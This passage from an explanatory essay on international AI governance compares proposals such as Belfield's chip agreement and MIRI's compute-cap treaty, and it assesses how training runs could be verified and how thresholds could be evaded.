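Belfield proposes four linked institutions. Each country would first require its developers to report large training runs, and perhaps later to get approval for them. An international agency would set common standards and eventually inspect data centres. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. The United States and its allies would also develop frontier models together. The threat to withhold chips could work because chips become outdated within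 a few years, so a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

Belfield expects the agency to begin without China because of the mistrust on both sides. The agency would then check America's allies more than America's main rival, and China would have another reason to make its own chips. The plan would at least give China a way to earn access to the best foreign chips, which a permanent export ban would not.

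Other proposals would limit AI development itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the nuclear and chemical treaties for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these rules:

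- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
- Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

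The United States and China would lead the agreement, which could last for decades. People could keep using existing models. Members could respond to violations by imposing sanctions or, ultimately, by disrupting a project.

The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of California's reporting threshold. It would have blocked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and that governments do not yet want it. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies these losses. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that researchers need more capable models to learn how to control them, would reject the treaty even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

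The same inspectors could also enforce a much milder rule. For example, two governments that refuse to halt development could use chip records and site visits to check that every training run above 10^26 operations goes through agreed safety tests.

### The size of a large training run

Large training runs are fairly easy to detect because they need so many chips. An H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, or 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, so finishing in 90 days would require some 32,000 chips. The chips, their servers and cooling would use roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. Newer chips are faster, so a developer needs fewer of them, but a site this powerful is still hard to hide.

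A cluster of 16 H100s, which MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

### Layers of verification

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware as of April 2026. The methods that a treaty between rivals needs most are generally the least developed.

| Layer | What works today | What is missing |
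|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Trade records can reveal some smuggling | A shared registry, which is feasible in the near term |
| Site inspection | Inspectors could start now | Legal access and enough inspectors |
| Power and network monitoring | It can find large sites and often recognise training | Proof that it works against someone trying to hide |
| On-chip measurement | Chips have basic performance counters | Counters that the owner cannot alter |
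| Whistleblowers | People can already report violations | Safe channels, especially in authoritarian countries |

Ansari studied hardware only, so the assessment of whistleblowers rests on other evidence.

#### Chip registries

In a registry, each advanced chip has a unique number, and companies report every sale. Belfield suggests it could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the best chips. A registry of new chips would miss those already sold, so Scher and colleagues want police and intelligence agencies to track them down. The registry would also need China's help to count chips made there.

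Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a coded question and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

#### Site inspections

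Inspectors can compare the chips in a data centre with the registry and look for tampering without examining every chip. If a developer had altered 1 percent of its chips, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But as Iraq showed, careful inspections of declared sites do not reveal secret ones.

#### Power and network monitoring

Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, and electricity records can show how much computing it might be doing. Neither can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has recognised training with 95 percent accuracy, but in tests where nobody tried to fool it.

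Even accurate monitoring software would cause many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are banned training runs, and the software judges 95 percent of both banned and legal jobs correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the banned runs but also about 50 legal jobs. Inspectors could use the alarms to decide where to look, but a government should not impose sanctions based on an alarm alone.

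#### On-chip measurement

A secure counter inside each chip could record how many operations it performs. The existing counters in an H100 help engineers find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to alter their readings. Designers have proposed a separate processor in a sealed case that erases its secret keys if someone breaks in. In another method, chips would save snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors would rerun some of the steps on computers that both sides trust to check the developer's account.

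Ansari cites an estimate that these methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work had begun in April 2026, the chips would come into widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips without the counters.

The counters would not have to be unbreakable. A state laboratory could cut into a few chips and change their circuits, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive and would leave traces that inspectors could find. A bigger danger is that a government could hide a flaw in the design before the factory makes the chips.

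#### Whistleblowers

Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced AI research, so inspectors could interview many of them. If 200 people knew about a secret project and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one of them reported it that year.

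That calculation is too optimistic because fear would keep some insiders from coming forward, especially in China, where they could face long prison sentences. Insider reports would therefore probably reveal more about American projects than Chinese ones. An agreement could partly correct this imbalance by offering asylum to informants and their families.

No single layer has to catch every violation. If a secret project had an even chance of escaping each of three independent layers, it would have only a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three. Those odds may deter cheating if the penalty is severe and the other side is willing to impose it.

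### How compute thresholds lose their force

A compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would become much easier to train:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips needed for 90 days |
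|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 |

After seven years, the developer could use a cluster too small to be monitored under MIRI's draft. The trend could slow, or a single advance could sharply reduce the computation needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut it by a factor of seven.

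Developers can also split a training run across many sites. Five unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s, linked over the internet, could perform 10^24 operations in a year if they lost no time communicating. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and one project's computers synchronised only every 38 minutes. Ansari notes that it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none sees the whole run. The companies would have to pool their records to detect this, as banks do to catch customers who split up suspicious payments.

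A third weakness is that a model can become more capable after its main training. Extra training for a particular task usually takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. A developer can also train a large model in secret and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Even without more training, a model that usually fails at an attack may succeed if its user can afford enough attempts.

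An agreement therefore has to let its members lower the threshold quickly and test what models can do, including when they have plenty of computing power. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. They are right that a limit on chips alone cannot hold if algorithms keep improving. But a better algorithm can fit in a notebook, so the ban would be the hardest part of their treaty to verify. In the United States, it could also violate the First Amendment.

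### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison say that AI is software with many civilian uses, that private companies develop it, and that no disaster like Hiroshima has made governments agree on the danger. Belfield replies that training frontier models still requires enormous physical sites, and that tests of new models can provide evidence of danger. He also points out that fewer manufacturers make advanced chips than make sensitive nuclear equipment.

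This reply works for training but not for finished models. Someone can copy a model onto a few drives and carry it across a border. Chips are also not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them the way they detect uranium. Inspectors would have to catch a dangerous model before its developer finished training it.

Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, extra warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit on them. By contrast, they see no obvious point beyond which more AI capability stops being useful. This is a strong reason to doubt that the United States and China will agree to stop at a fixed level. It matters less for an agreement on safety tests, which would let both keep developing AI.

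Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because failures hold lessons too. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that China would reject any treaty that seemed designed to preserve an American lead.

#### Secrecy

Data centres hold valuable models, customers' private data and sometimes military work, so both countries would worry about spies among the inspectors. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and let inspectors visit. AI inspectors could use equipment that confirms whether a run broke a rule without revealing the model or its data, but engineers would first have to make it secure and affordable. Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs could be similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspections. But governments do not yet consider AI as dangerous as nuclear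 weapons, and may be less willing to accept the intrusion.

#### Abuse of inspection and control

The fear of spying is reasonable. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspectors in a Chinese data centre could try to steal a model or prepare an attack on the site. To reduce this risk, engineers from both countries could examine all equipment beforehand, and inspectors could leave behind any device they used for the host to take apart.

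Remote controls raise a bigger worry because some designs would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a coded permit. Whoever issued the permits could then shut down another country's AI industry. Foreign governments that lost access to American models in June 2026 have good reason to reject such a switch. Designers have suggested requiring approval from several governments, but Ansari rates that idea as speculative.

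Governments could also turn the system against their own people. A register of chips and researchers could help officials suppress critics or protect favoured companies from competition. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people could control a superintelligent system. That reply depends on superintelligence being close and on somebody being able to control it, and it does little to address the immediate harm to researchers under surveillance.

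An agreement that monitored large data centres but left individual researchers alone would be much harder for governments to use against their citizens. It would miss some advances in algorithms, which MIRI considers a serious gap.
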